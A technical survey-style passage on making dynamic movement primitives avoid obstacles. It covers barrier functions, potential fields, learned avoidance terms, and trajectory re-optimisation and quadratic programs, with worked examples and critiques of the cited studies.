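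Salehi, Rotithor and Dani (2022) use a similar argument in *Robust Learning of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Safety and Stability Properties*, where the motion model is learned rather than h. They enforce a stricter barrier condition at sampled points so that the original condition also holds between them. Their proof assumes known limits on how fast the functions change and on the model's error, which they cannot measure directly. A primitive's equations are known, so its planned motion avoids that uncertainty, but learning h requires the same kind of assumption.

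Long and colleagues replace the fixed error bound with a probability. They run the network several times with random parts switched off and treat the spread of the results as a measure of its uncertainty. The controller then changes the planned joint velocity as little as needed for the barrier condition to hold with probability at least 1 − ε. The condition must hold with that probability for every error distribution within a chosen distance of the sampled errors. *A Shared-Autonomy Construction Robotic System for Overhead Works* (2025) uses the same approach on a construction robot.

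Such a condition is weaker than a hard constraint. It also applies to each control step separately, so the risk can accumulate. With ε = 0.001, every 1,000-step motion could violate the barrier condition at some step without exceeding the per-step limit.

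## Repulsive forces and learned avoidance

The oldest and cheapest way to make a primitive avoid obstacles is a coupling term, an extra force that pushes the arm away from things in its path. The equation for acceleration becomes

τv̇ = K(g − x) − Dv − K(g − x₀)s + Kf(s) + P(x, v)

where P is the push. The learned weights stay as they are. A controller can recompute P in every control cycle from the current positions of the arm and the obstacles, so the arm can react to an object that moves or suddenly appears. Even *SafeDMPs* (2026), a method that adds formal safety to primitives, lists such terms among their basic extensions.

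Gutierrez and colleagues credit Park, Hoffmann and colleagues (2008) with first combining primitives and repulsive fields, in *Movement reproduction and obstacle avoidance with dynamic movement primitives and potential fields*. In that paper, a robot arm repeated a placing movement while smoothly avoiding a small ball.

### Potential fields

The simplest push comes from a potential U, a function that rises as the arm nears the obstacle. The arm accelerates "downhill", so P = −∇U. Khatib's potential from the 1980s is static, meaning that it depends only on the distance d to the obstacle:

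U = (η/2)(1/d − 1/d₀)² for d ≤ d₀, and 0 further away

The push is then η(1/d − 1/d₀)/d², directly away from the obstacle. If d₀ = 10 cm, η = 0.01 (in metres and seconds) and τ = 1 s, and we ignore the spring and damper, an arm that coasts straight at the obstacle at 0.5 m/s stops 6.7 cm away, with a peak deceleration of 11 m/s². With a field a hundred times weaker, the arm stops 1.7 cm away and the peak deceleration rises to 18 m/s².

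The spring still pulls towards the goal. With K = 150 and a goal 20 cm behind the obstacle, the spring force and the repulsive force cancel 5.1 cm in front of the obstacle, and the arm stops. Whether it stays there depends on the obstacle's shape. If the arm slips sideways by a small distance y, the spring pulls it back with a force Ky. The repulsive force has the same strength as the spring's pull, Kℓ, where ℓ is the distance to the goal. It now points outwards by an angle y/R, where R is the radius of curvature of the surface of equal distance from the obstacle through the arm's position. Its sideways part is Kℓy/R, which is smaller than Ky if R > ℓ, so the standstill is stable under that condition.

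If a ball stands between the arm and the goal, R is the distance to the ball's centre, which is less than ℓ, and even a slight disturbance sends the arm around the ball. In front of a wide flat board, R is infinite and the arm stays stuck away from the goal, which is called a deadlock. Ginesi and colleagues therefore suggested in 2019 sometimes replacing flat-sided obstacles with rounder ellipsoids, even though these take up more of the workspace. Park and colleagues warned that several obstacles together can also create a deadlock.

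In *Robot Control based on Motor Primitives*, Lachner and Hogan (2023) simulated a different kind of controller with an added repulsive force. They had to build in a 2 cm sideways offset. Without it, the hand could get stuck, or go around the wrong side and bring the arm's links into contact with the obstacle.

A static potential does have one strong property, which follows from the energy of the system:

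E = ½‖v‖² + ½K‖x − g‖² + U

The damper removes energy, and the terms containing s fade so fast that they can add only a finite amount. E therefore stays finite, and since U is infinite at the obstacle, the arm can never reach it. In the ideal equations, a static field keeps the arm off a stationary obstacle but does not guarantee that it reaches the goal. This result depends on the arm always being able to produce the acceleration the field requires, and it applies only to the point that the primitive controls.

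Park and colleagues found the static field's avoidance too rough because it ignores how fast the arm is moving and in which direction. When they simulated a moving obstacle, the arm oscillated. Their alternative is a dynamic potential:

U = λ(cos θ)^β ‖v‖/d for θ < 90°, and 0 otherwise

Here θ is the angle between the arm's velocity and the direction to the obstacle, λ sets the strength, and β = 2. The push is strong when the arm moves quickly towards a nearby obstacle and absent when it moves away. For a moving obstacle, v is the velocity relative to the obstacle. With this potential, the simulated arm passed the moving obstacle smoothly.

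The push vanishes at zero speed, so it cannot hold the arm still, but it can slow the arm almost to a stop. With λ = 0.2 and the same spring and goal as before, an arm heading straight for the obstacle moves at about 16 mm/s when it is 1 cm away and at 0.15 mm/s when it is 1 mm away. In practice this is another deadlock, with almost no clearance left.

Park and colleagues also used the spare freedom of a seven-joint arm to keep its links away from the obstacle. They simulated 100 movements for each setting, with obstacles at random positions between the robot's base and the hand's path. When the potential acted on the point of the arm nearest the obstacle, 96.7% of the movements reached the goal in time without a collision. When it acted on the hand, only 75.9% did, but the hand stayed closer to the demonstrated path.

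### Steering around the obstacle

A year later, Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the potential with a model of how people steer around obstacles:

P = λRv · θe^(−βθ)

R rotates the velocity by 90° away from the obstacle, so the push changes the arm's direction but not its speed. With the paper's settings, λ = 1,000 and β = 20/π, the arm turns fastest, at 58 radians per second, when the obstacle is 9° off its course. The rate falls to 19 radians per second at 30° and to less than 0.1 at 90°.

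Hoffmann and colleagues proved that this term never prevents the arm from reaching the goal. A push at right angles to the motion does no work, so the energy of the spring and the motion (E without U) obeys Ė = −vᵀDv once the terms in s have faded, taking τ = 1. This energy falls whenever the arm moves, and the arm can come to rest only at the goal, because anywhere else the spring would set it moving again. The pushes from several obstacles are all at right angles to the motion, so the proof holds for any number of stationary obstacles. For a moving obstacle, the push is at right angles to the relative velocity and can add energy, so the proof fails. They argue that most moving obstacles eventually leave or stop, after which the arm converges as before.

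The steering term thus guarantees that the arm reaches the goal but not that it avoids obstacles, the reverse of the static potential. At θ = 0 the push is zero, so an arm heading straight at an obstacle hits it. In their illustration, the researchers moved the goals slightly off the line through the start and the obstacle. Pairet and colleagues call the range of weak reactions around θ = 0 the dead zone. The term also can't brake the arm, and its turns are very sharp. At 0.5 m/s, the peak turning rate requires a sideways acceleration of 29 m/s².

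The formula also doesn't include the distance to the obstacle, so a post 2 m away produces the same push as one 10 cm away at the same angle. In a simulation with two obstacles, Ginesi and colleagues found that this made the path oscillate early in the motion.

### From points to solid objects

All of these terms treat an obstacle as a point. An engineer can cover a solid object with points, but it is hard to know in advance how many are needed. Ginesi and colleagues needed 50 for a single ellipse before the steering term kept the trajectory clear of it. Reacting only to the nearest point takes less computation but makes the motion less smooth, because the nearest point keeps changing.

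Their own potentials use the function C that describes an ellipsoid or superquadric and is zero on its surface:

- Static: U = A·e^(−aC)/C
- Dynamic: U = λ(cos θ)^β ‖v‖/C^η

In the dynamic version, θ is the angle between the velocity and the direction straight towards the surface. The static potential is infinite on the surface and falls off quickly with distance, which leaves more of the workspace usable. Neither version guarantees that the arm reaches the goal. Ginesi and colleagues consider deadlocks unlikely and suggest adding a disturbance to free the arm if one occurs.

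They first compared all five terms in a two-dimensional simulation, in which a spiral path ran into an ellipse and later also a circle. The dynamic potential for solid objects kept the motion closest to the original path and gave the steadiest acceleration. Then they compared their two potentials on robots:

| Test | Static potential | Dynamic potential |
|---|---|---|
| Three simulated mobile robots crossing paths | avoided obstacles, less smoothly | smoother near the obstacles |
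| Panda arm carrying a ring past a peg | no glitch | vertical glitch at the peg |
| da Vinci surgical robot, same task at a smaller scale | reached the goal smoothly | failed to reach the goal in two movements |
| Real mobile robot, box added early | slight oscillation before the box | slight oscillation after the box |
| Real mobile robot, box added late, then removed | few oscillations | swung backwards before the box |

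The dynamic potential did best in simulation, but Ginesi and colleagues concluded that the static one performed better in all the experiments on real robots. They explain that the Panda's glitch occurred because the goal and the start were at different heights, so the spring's upward pull added to a push that itself depended on the upward speed. Tuning probably also caused trouble, since the da Vinci used the same settings as the much larger Panda, and the researchers had to lower λ when they moved from the simulated mobile robots to the real one.

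### Learning the push

Instead of designing P, one can record how people move around an obstacle and learn the push from that. Rai, Sutanto and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Feedback Terms for Reactive Planning and Control*, recorded 21 movements without an obstacle and fitted one primitive to them. They then placed a sphere, a cube or a cylinder at 40 different positions and recorded 15 avoidance movements for each. From every such movement they computed the push that would have caused it. In the notation used here, that is

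P_target = τv̇ − K(g − x) + Dv + K(g − x₀)s − Kf(s)

This is the same backward calculation that gives the forcing term, except that f is now known. A small neural network learned to predict the push from 17 numbers, including the hand's velocity, its distance from the obstacle and its position relative to several points on the obstacle.

A network's output in an unfamiliar situation is hard to predict, so the researchers restricted it. They removed any push along the line from start to goal, gradually reduced the rest to zero once the hand had passed the obstacle, and ignored obstacles beyond the goal. These rules help the arm reach the goal, but they do not enforce any clearance, and the first one prevents the push from slowing the arm's progress towards the obstacle.

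The networks never hit an obstacle at the positions used for training, but this was an easy test, since the plain primitive hit one in only 4 of those 120 cases. For a harder test, Rai and colleagues placed spheres at 63 new positions close to the path, and the plain primitive hit 35 of them. The network trained on cubes hit none, the one trained on cylinders hit one, and the one trained on spheres hit two. The sphere network's worst collision was as deep as the plain primitive's worst. A single network trained on all three shapes did worse than the separate ones.

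Their comparison also tested a 2014 model by some of the same researchers. That model learned how much weight to give hand-designed features such as distance and heading. Gutierrez and colleagues write that it keeps the guarantee of reaching the goal, but in this test it did not always reach it.

Pairet and colleagues kept the steering formula and learned only its settings. They first removed the dead zone and made the push depend on distance:

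P = λRv · exp(−θ²/ψ²) · exp(−κd²)

The push is now strongest for a nearly head-on course. It is still at right angles to the motion, so the energy argument still applies. On an exactly head-on course the plane of the turn is undefined, so the software has to pick a direction. A second term can guide this choice, for example by favoring a path over an obstacle instead of down into the table.

The researchers generated the training data in simulation, without human demonstrations. They simulated 100 ellipses in the middle of a 1 m path, tried 125,000 combinations of λ, ψ and κ on each, and kept those that avoided a collision. They then trained networks to choose the settings from the size of the ellipse and the desired clearance. Because a detour takes longer, the method also increases τ in proportion to the estimated length of the new path. Without this increase, the arm ended further from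 the goal when the required clearance was large.

In 1,200 tests with the ellipses from training, the method caused no collisions. In 4,000 tests with new three-dimensional obstacles, it caused two, each 0.5 mm deep. Both involved an obstacle 40 cm long and 50 cm wide and high, in the middle of a path only 50 cm long. The researchers had specified 15 cm of clearance, but the smallest clearance was 6 cm even on the 1 m paths, which had no collisions. On a real Panda arm, the method kept more than 15 cm from a box, a pile of bottles and a group of six objects, none of which were used in training.

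### Learning the whole detour

A robot can also learn to choose new weights for the forcing term, which removes the need for a push. Urbaniak, Agostini and colleagues (2025), in *Obstacle Avoidance using Dynamic Movement Primitives and Reinforcement Learning*, generate the training data from one artificial demonstration:

1. Start with a smooth straight-line motion calculated from a polynomial.
2. Add random noise to the weights to make a set of variations.
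3. Give each variation a cost S. The cost falls as the motion bulges further out, and it rises if the motion crosses set boundaries, starts abruptly or is jerky.
4. Average the variations, giving each the importance exp(−c(S − S_min)/(S_max − S_min)), where c is a constant, so that the cheapest count most.
5. Store the resulting weights and repeat from step 2.

Each repetition tends to produce a motion that clears a slightly larger obstacle, so one run yields weights for a range of sizes. Fifty runs took 40 minutes and produced about 5,100 motions. The main model describes an obstacle by its height and the points along the path where it begins and ends. A neural network learned in 11 seconds to turn these three values into weights. The motion lies in a plane that the robot can rotate about the line from start to goal, so the same weights can take the arm over the obstacle or to either side.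 When a depth camera supplies the obstacle's dimensions, the robot has a path within 0.2 s.

The network makes small errors, which may cause a collision if the path bulges too little but only lengthen the path if it bulges too far. Urbaniak and colleagues therefore enlarge the obstacle on every side by 2% of the start-to-goal distance, or 1 cm for a 50 cm movement. With this offset, the model avoided the obstacle in all 1,000 random test cases.

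They then simulated an arm carrying a cube past a wall of blocks and dropping it into a cup. Of 50 random scenes, 49 had a solution. A simpler model, which uses one number and assumes a symmetrical obstacle halfway along the path, found no collision-free motion in 13 of them. In those scenes, a collision check on the planned path kept the arm safe by rejecting the model's motion before the arm moved. The robot then fell back on RRT-Connect, a planner that grows two trees of random arm poses, one from the start and one from the goal, until they meet. RRT-Connect solved all 49 scenes but had the longest planning and execution times on average.

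Tight spaces were harder. The researchers trained another model to lower a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 5 mm. All 20 attempts succeeded, but in two the peg touched the box first. A third model had to pass through a gap with a tolerance of 2 cm, and one of its 20 runs ended in a collision inside the gap. An offset cannot help there, because moving the path away from one wall brings it closer to the other.

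On a real UR5 arm, the main model avoided various household objects, and the motion stayed smooth even when it lasted only 3 s. The camera software could not measure how far a held object stuck out, so the researchers adjusted the offset by hand. Errors also grow with the length of the movement, the software treats several obstacles as one large box, and accuracy drops for obstacles outside the range used in training.

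### Success rates and hard constraints

A success rate depends on which scenes the researchers chose to test. In the 4,000 tests by Pairet and colleagues, the plain primitive's path hit the obstacle in 1,296. Their 99.95% success rate therefore includes 2,704 tests in which the plain primitive would have avoided the obstacle anyway. The failure rate is 0.05% across all the tests, but 0.15% across those that needed a detour.

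The failures are also concentrated in certain scenes, such as those with a narrow gap or a large obstacle on a short path. A robot that works in such a scene every day will fail far more often than average. Even no collisions in 1,000 random cases would only limit the likely failure rate in similar cases, and could not rule out a collision in the next one.

A repulsive force is one of several forces acting on the motion, and the clearance it produces depends on the spring, the forcing term, the speed and the gains. The barrier condition limits the resulting motion directly, whatever forces produce it. To get the same assurance from a repulsive force, an engineer would have to show that it is strong enough in every state the arm can reach, and that the arm can follow it. The energy argument for the static potential shows the first for a stationary obstacle, but the second is difficult to show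 because the potential can produce unlimited accelerations.

These methods are still sensible when an occasional touch is harmless, as with a slow, light arm among soft objects. A coupling term also suits open spaces with moving obstacles, where it lets the robot react immediately without running an optimiser.

If contact is unacceptable but the scene is fixed, a learned method can still propose the path. The engineer simulates the motion with the repulsive force or the new weights included, and sends it to the arm only if it stays clear of every obstacle. If the motion fails this check, a slower planner plans the path instead, as RRT-Connect did in the 13 scenes with the blocks.

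## Re-optimising the whole motion before it starts

An optimiser can enforce the obstacle constraint while it searches for new weights, instead of checking the path afterwards. Shaw and colleagues introduced this approach in a 2022 preprint and presented it at the robotics conference IROS in 2023. The result is still an ordinary primitive, with the same equations but different weights.

### The optimisation problem

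The method keeps the learned weights wᵢ and subtracts a change ζᵢ from each, so the forcing term becomes

f̃(s) = s · Σᵢ (wᵢ − ζᵢ)ψᵢ(s) / Σᵢ ψᵢ(s)

The optimiser then minimises Σᵢ ζᵢ² subject to these conditions:

- The motion obeys the primitive's equations, with f̃ in place of f.
- The motion begins at the given start.
- The barrier condition ḣ + γh ≥ 0 holds.

Shaw and colleagues minimise the changes so that the motion stays smooth and close to the demonstration. If the nominal motion already meets every condition, the optimal solution is ζ = 0 and the robot repeats that motion exactly.

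The phase depends only on time, so the equations are linear in the position, the velocity and the weights. Each change therefore adds a bump of fixed shape to the path:

x(t) = x_nom(t) − Σᵢ ζᵢφᵢ(t)

Here φᵢ is the response of the spring and damper to the i-th Gaussian alone. The factor s makes later bumps smaller. With α = 4, s falls to 0.135 halfway through the motion, so shifting the spring's anchor by 1 cm there needs a weight change about seven times as large as at the start, which adds about 55 times as much to Σζ². The optimiser therefore tends to bend the path early, and a small change in the weights does not always mean a small change in the path.

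An optional condition limits the deviation directly:

‖x(t) − x_nom(t)‖ ≤ ε

The deviation limit ε applies to the distance between the two motions at the same instant, so a delay also counts as a deviation. An arm that follows the nominal path at 0.5 m/s but runs 0.1 s late has deviated by 5 cm. If the only way around a box needs an 8 cm detour, the problem has no solution with ε = 5 cm.

### From equations to a solver

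These conditions apply at every instant, but a solver can handle only finitely many. Direct collocation reduces them to a finite number. The Python package for robot optimisation described in *PYROBOCOP* (Raghunathan, Jha and Romeres, 2021) divides the duration into short intervals and represents the motion in each by a polynomial. It requires the equations to hold at one to five instants per interval, called collocation points, and enforces the inequalities only there. *An Introduction to Trajectory Optimization* (Kelly, 2017) teaches such methods through worked examples, from a one-dimensional toy problem to a walking robot.

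Shaw and colleagues use the package as follows:

1. The engineer supplies the learned weights, the start and goal, the spring and damper constants, h, γ and the number of collocation points n.
2. PyRoboCOP writes out the equations and the barrier condition at the n points. The positions and velocities at those points become unknowns alongside the changes ζ.
3. IPOPT, an open-source solver, searches for values that meet all the conditions with the smallest Σζ².
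4. The software subtracts each ζᵢ from its weight.
5. It integrates the primitive with the new weights, and a controller makes the arm track the resulting positions and velocities.

With three axes, 20 Gaussians per axis and 50 points, the solver has to find 60 weight changes and 300 positions and velocities.

The integration in step 5 can produce a slightly different path from the one the solver found. *PyRoboCOP* (Raghunathan, Jha and Romeres, 2022) uses the implicit Euler method, which applies the velocity at the end of each interval to the whole interval. With K = 150 and τ = 1 s, a deviation from the anchor that decays as e^(−12.2t) should shrink to 29% of its size in 0.1 s, but one Euler step of that length gives 45%. With steps of 0.02 s, the exact value is 78% and Euler gives 80%. A coarse solution can therefore be wrong even at the collocation points.

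### What the barrier condition adds to h ≥ 0

Requiring h ≥ 0 at every instant would already be a hard constraint. The barrier condition is stricter because it also limits the speed of approach, which forces a moving arm to keep some distance.

Suppose a gripper passes a ball of radius R along a straight line at a steady speed u, and the line runs at a distance b from the ball's centre. Let θ be the angle at the centre between the gripper and the closest point of the line. The gripper is then b/cos θ from the centre and approaches the ball at u sin θ, so the barrier condition requires

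b ≥ cos θ · (R + (u/γ) sin θ) for every θ from 0° to 90°

With R = 10 cm, u = 30 cm/s and γ = 2 per second, the right-hand side peaks at 15.2 cm, so the gripper must stay at least 5.2 cm from the ball, whereas h ≥ 0 would let it touch the surface. With γ = 10 per second, the required clearance is only 4 mm.

In *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020) measured a similar effect. They steered a simulated point around a circle of radius 1.5 m, planning a few steps ahead and replanning after each step. With a plain distance constraint, the point touched the circle when planning 7, 15 or 30 steps ahead, and with 5 steps the problem became infeasible near the circle. With a barrier condition, planning 5 steps ahead was enough to get around it. The smallest clearance was 0.11 m at γ = 0.5 and 1.48 m at γ = 0.1, where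 γ is the largest fraction of h that the point may lose in one step. Part of the benefit came from reacting to the circle earlier, which matters less when the optimiser plans the whole motion at once.

The condition that provides the extra clearance also excludes some safe motions that pass an obstacle quickly at close range. Zeng and colleagues warn that a very small γ can leave no solution. Shaw and colleagues say that the existence of a barrier function is both necessary and sufficient for staying in the safe set. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) prove necessity only for closed and bounded safe sets, and with some increasing function of h in place of γh. A safe motion may well violate the condition for a γ chosen in advance.

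### The experiments

In simulation, Shaw and colleagues took a motion a person had taught by hand and placed spheres and boxes in its way. They also required the motion to stay inside a cone, built from circles along an axis with radii that depend on height. The optimiser found a motion that satisfied the constraints in every case.

They then compared the method with the dynamic potential of Park and colleagues on a straight-line motion. The primitive using the potential got stuck among the obstacles short of the goal, while the re-optimised primitive reached it. The new weights are still finite, so the usual convergence proof applies and the re-optimised primitive cannot stop permanently anywhere but the goal. The researchers arranged the obstacles to create a trap, so the comparison does not show how often either method would fail in ordinary scenes.

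Tests on two robots followed:

| Task | Robot | New constraint | Result with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking a block | Kinova Gen3 | box in the path | cleared the box |
| Moving a chess knight | Kinova Gen3 | obstacle on the board | cleared the obstacle |
| Drawing a rectangle and a triangle | Mitsubishi Electric Assista | forbidden areas on the whiteboard | drew around them and kept the overall shape |

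These are demonstrations without trial counts or measured clearances. They show that real arms can follow the re-optimised motions, but not how reliably the method finds them.

A further test used a bin-picking motion with new goals. Without obstacles, the re-optimised motion was identical to the plain primitive's. With obstacles, it kept the general shape and bent only where necessary. A solution for one goal is not guaranteed to avoid the obstacles when used for another, because moving the goal shifts the path relative to them.

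### Between the collocation points

In the block-stacking problem, Shaw and colleagues also varied the number of collocation points. The path still hit the obstacle with 10 points but not with 50. Computation time rose nonlinearly with the number of points when they ran unoptimised code on a laptop.

In the preprint, Shaw and colleagues claim that any solution is guaranteed to stay in the safe set. In one version of the IROS paper, they add that the barrier condition applies at the collocation points. This qualification is essential, but even at those points the condition does not ensure h ≥ 0.

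A gripper moving at a steady 50 cm/s can go straight through a wide wall 6 cm thick and still satisfy the barrier condition at every collocation point, if γ = 10 per second and the points are 0.2 s apart. This happens when one point is 5 cm in front of the wall, where the permitted approach speed is exactly 50 cm/s. The next point is 10 cm further on, inside the wall and 1 cm from its far face. There h is −1 cm, so the condition requires h to rise at 10 cm/s or more, and it is rising at 50 cm/s because the gripper is on its way out.

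The fix is to require h ≥ δ at every collocation point as well, with a margin δ large enough to cover the gaps. The argument used to space samples in a replay also gives the size of δ. If two neighbouring points are a path length L apart, every position between them is within L/2 of one of them. A signed distance changes by no more than the distance moved, so h is at least δ − L/2 there, and choosing δ ≥ L/2 keeps h ≥ 0 along the whole gap. The argument also works for the smooth minimum of several signed distances, but not for the unitless functions that describe ellipsoids, which can change by more than the distance moved.

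On a 1 m path with evenly spaced points, including one at each end, 10 points leave nine gaps of 11.1 cm and need a margin of 5.6 cm. With 50 points, the margin is 1.0 cm. Collocation points are usually spaced evenly in time, though, and an arm moves fastest in the middle of its motion. A common model of a smooth reach, the minimum-jerk polynomial, peaks at 1.875 times its average speed, which nearly doubles the margin:

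| Collocation points on a 1 m path | Margin at steady speed (cm) | Margin for a smooth reach (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

A large margin keeps the robot out of narrow passages. With a margin of 5.6 cm, even a point-sized gripper cannot pass through an opening less than 11.2 cm wide.

The same reasoning allows a smaller margin where the obstacles are far away. If the signed distances at two neighbouring points are h₁ and h₂, then h is at least (h₁ + h₂ − L)/2 between them, because h can fall and rise by at most L in total. For example, if two points are 11 cm apart along the path and both are 20 cm from a box, the clearance between them is at least 14.5 cm. An engineer can start with a coarse solution, integrate the new primitive, and measure L along the resulting path rather than the nominal one, because a detour makes the path longer.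 Wherever h₁ + h₂ < L, the engineer adds a collocation point and solves again.

### The missing factor s

In both the preprint and the IROS paper, Shaw and colleagues print the forcing term without the factor s:

f̃(s) = Σᵢ (wᵢ − ζᵢ)ψᵢ(s) / Σᵢ ψᵢ(s)

Gutierrez and colleagues include the factor in their survey, and the convergence proof depends on it. Without it, the forcing term approaches a constant f̃(0) instead of going to zero. If the force is written as Kf̃, the arm then comes to rest where K(g − x) + Kf̃(0) = 0, so x = g + f̃(0).

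The learned weights alone may cause little error at the goal, because a demonstration that ends at rest there requires almost no force at the end, but the changes ζ can add force there. If the last Gaussian dominates near s = 0 and its weight changes by 2 cm, the arm stops about 2 cm from the goal. Minimising Σζ² discourages this but does not prevent it, and the printed problem has no condition on the end point. The preprint allows a cost on the final state, but that is only a soft constraint.

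Restoring s solves the problem for any finite weights. PyRoboCOP can also fix the position at the final instant, but if f̃(0) is not zero and the controller does not stop the primitive at that moment, the spring then pulls the arm away from the goal.

The software may well have used different equations from the printed ones. Shaw and colleagues report that in the bin-picking test the motion inverted and scaled with the new goal, as it would if the primitive included the factor (g − x₀). The printed equations also lack this factor, so they could not produce that behaviour.

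If the software multiplies the forcing term by (g − x₀), as in the older form, no choice of ζ can lift the arm over a box when the start and goal are at the same height.

### One motion from one start

Ames and colleagues define a barrier function by an inequality that holds at every state in a region containing the safe set. Shaw and colleagues enforce the inequality along a single trajectory, so the proof covers only that trajectory.

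If h depends on position alone, no choice of weights can satisfy the full definition. A primitive's state includes its velocity, and a gripper moving at 1 m/s towards a box 1 cm away violates the condition for any reasonable γ, whatever the weights. Covering such states requires an h that also accounts for speed and braking.

If someone pushes the arm aside during the motion, the primitive continues along a path that the optimiser never evaluated. Because the equations are linear, the effect of a small push can be estimated separately from the planned motion. A displacement of 3 cm with no added velocity decays without overshooting, so a plan with more than 3 cm of clearance throughout remains safe. A harder push, or one that also changes the speed, needs a larger margin or a method that corrects the motion as it happens.

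### When the solver fails

Obstacles make the optimisation non-convex. Suppose one set of weights takes the gripper to the left of a post and another takes it to the right. Because the path is linear in the weights, averaging the two sets also averages the paths, and the average path can go through the post. According to MIT's course text *Underactuated Robotics*, solvers can reliably find the global optimum when the equations and constraints are linear and the objective is linear or quadratic. Workspace limits made of separate planes keep the problem in that class, but box-shaped and ball-shaped obstacles do not.

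IPOPT searches only locally on non-convex problems. Raghunathan and colleagues list three consequences for PyRoboCOP: it finds only local solutions, it may need a good initial guess to find even those, and it cannot detect that a problem has no solution. When IPOPT gets stuck, it can print a message that the problem "may be infeasible", according to the documentation from COIN-OR, the open-source project behind the solver. The caution is appropriate, because a local solver can stop at such a point even when a solution exists, as Artelys warns in *Feasibility and infeasibility*, a manual page for its similar solver Knitro.

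A thin wall makes this likely. For a point inside the wall, the nearest surface is usually the front or back face, so the gradient of h points forwards or backwards along the path rather than up over the wall. An initial guess that already passes over the wall makes the solver much more likely to succeed. The engineer can get one from a repulsive force or a learned detour, fit weights to that path, and start the search from there.

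If several starting paths fail, other changes may still help:

- A larger γ or a longer duration τ relaxes the limit on approach speed.
- A larger ε allows a wider detour.
- More Gaussians let the path bend more sharply.
- More collocation points permit a smaller margin, which can reopen a narrow passage.

If none of these works, a general motion planner can search for a path that does not depend on the primitive's weights.

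Each new obstacle, start, goal or duration requires a new solution. Shaw and colleagues do not expect to solve such problems in real time in general. IPOPT also makes poor use of a previous solution as a starting point, so solving again after a box moves 1 cm can take nearly as much computation as solving for a new scene. They suggest using an active-set solver instead for faster updates. In its present form, the method suits repetitive work in a fixed scene, where the robot can reuse one solution many times.

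The constraint also covers only the end-effector's position, not the elbow or the rest of the arm. Shaw and colleagues leave joint limits and self-collision to future work, because these need barrier functions that are both smooth and quick to compute.

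## Adjusting the weights with a quadratic program, before and during the motion

A quadratic program is an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Solvers often find the best solution within milliseconds, so a robot can solve a new program while it moves. To use a quadratic program with a primitive, an engineer has to express the position, speed and acceleration as linear functions of the weights.

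### Storing the position instead of the force

Sidiropoulos and Doulgeri (2020), in *A Reversible Dynamic Movement Primitive formulation*, did this by using the weighted Gaussians to describe the position directly. Here the phase σ rises from 0 to 1 during the motion. If Ψᵢ(σ) is the i-th Gaussian divided by the sum of all of them, the reference motion is

x_ref = x₀ + k Σᵢ wᵢ(Ψᵢ(σ) − Ψᵢ(0))

where k stretches the stored motion so that it ends at g. A spring and damper pull the output x towards this reference:

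ẍ = ẍ_ref − D(ẋ − ẋ_ref) − K(x − x_ref)

The gap e = x − x_ref obeys ë + Dė + Ke = 0, so it dies out. If the motion begins on the reference, the gap stays zero and x_ref is the output. Its position at any instant then comes straight from the formula, without integration, and differentiating the Gaussians gives the speed and acceleration:

ẋ = k Σᵢ wᵢΨᵢ′σ̇

ẍ = k Σᵢ wᵢ(Ψᵢ″σ̇² + Ψᵢ′σ̈)

The factor k depends on the weights, so the optimiser works with the products kwᵢ. Position, speed and acceleration are linear in these products, apart from the constant x₀.

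Sidiropoulos and Doulgeri also showed that the older form of the primitive reduces to the same spring equation, with the rescaled and retimed demonstration as its reference. The two forms therefore produce the same paths apart from fitting errors, and the new one has the same over-scaling. The new form's practical advantages are that fitting needs only the recorded positions and that running the phase backwards retraces the path exactly. In one test, a UR5e arm inserting a ring received a deliberately wrong target and hit a surface. It backed out along its own path and completed the insertion once it had the right target.

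The classical primitive can also lead to a quadratic program, since each of its weights adds a bump of fixed shape to the path, though the same group, at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, later argued that it could not. But computing those bumps requires integrating the spring-damper equations, and doing so again whenever the timing changes. The new form gives the bumps by formula, and each Gaussian mainly affects its own part of the motion.

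### The program for a whole motion

The group's offline program adjusts the weights before the motion starts. If x_d is the nominal motion, it minimises

Σⱼ [(1 − λ)(x(σⱼ) − x_d(σⱼ))² + λ(ẋ(σⱼ) − ẋ_d(σⱼ))²]

subject to upper and lower limits on position, speed and acceleration at sampled instants. Further conditions fix all three at the start and the end, so the motion still arrives at g. The group's simulation used 30 Gaussians and 200 instants, which gives each axis 30 unknown weights and 600 pairs of limits.

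If two sets of weights satisfy these linear limits, their average does too, which was not the case with the post in the previous section. Because of this, and because the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares, the solver cannot get stuck in a worse local solution. It can also establish that no solution exists.

Setting λ = 0 keeps the path close to the nominal one, while λ = 1 preserves the speed profile. Suppose the nominal height follows a parabola that peaks at 60 cm, the height limit is 50 cm, and no other limits apply. With λ = 0, the arm follows the parabola below 50 cm and stays at 50 cm for the middle 41% of the motion. With λ = 1, it touches the limit for only 9% of the motion but travels lower elsewhere. A quarter of the way through, it is at 40 cm instead of 45 cm. In the group's simulation of a UR5e, λ = 0 likewise flattened the path against the height limit, while λ = 1 shrank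 the motion but kept its shape.

Hannus, Nguyen Le and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Manipulation of Deformable Objects using Imitation Learning*, tested the offline program independently on two Franka arms that opened crumpled plastic bags with a fast motion. They applied it to joint angles and set the limits at 98% of the strictest specified values to allow for numerical errors. Two other methods met the limits by increasing τ, which slows all the joints together. Motions from the quadratic program consistently reached the targets for volume and opening area with all three bags. The slower motions reached them with only one bag, and only when it started uncrumpled. The program let each joint reach high speeds independently, but it distorted the path. Hannus and colleagues therefore optimised for position, to reduce the risk of the arms hitting each other.

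That distortion matters near obstacles, because changing the weights to meet a speed limit can move the arm into a box unless the quadratic program also includes the box as a constraint. A method that changes only the timing keeps the path, so a path that clears the box still clears it. *Phase-Independent Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2024) does this by optimising the phase under limits on joint speed and acceleration.

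### An earlier program that matched accelerations

*A novel approach to dynamic movement imitation based on quadratic programming* (Cardoso, Jamone and Bernardino, 2015) describes the acceleration as a weighted sum of Gaussians in time. Integrating this sum once gives the velocity and twice gives the position, so all three are linear in the weights here too. The quadratic program matches the demonstrated acceleration as closely as possible while fixing the position and velocity at both ends. It can also impose limits at sampled instants and make the motion pass through given points, called via-points, at chosen times.

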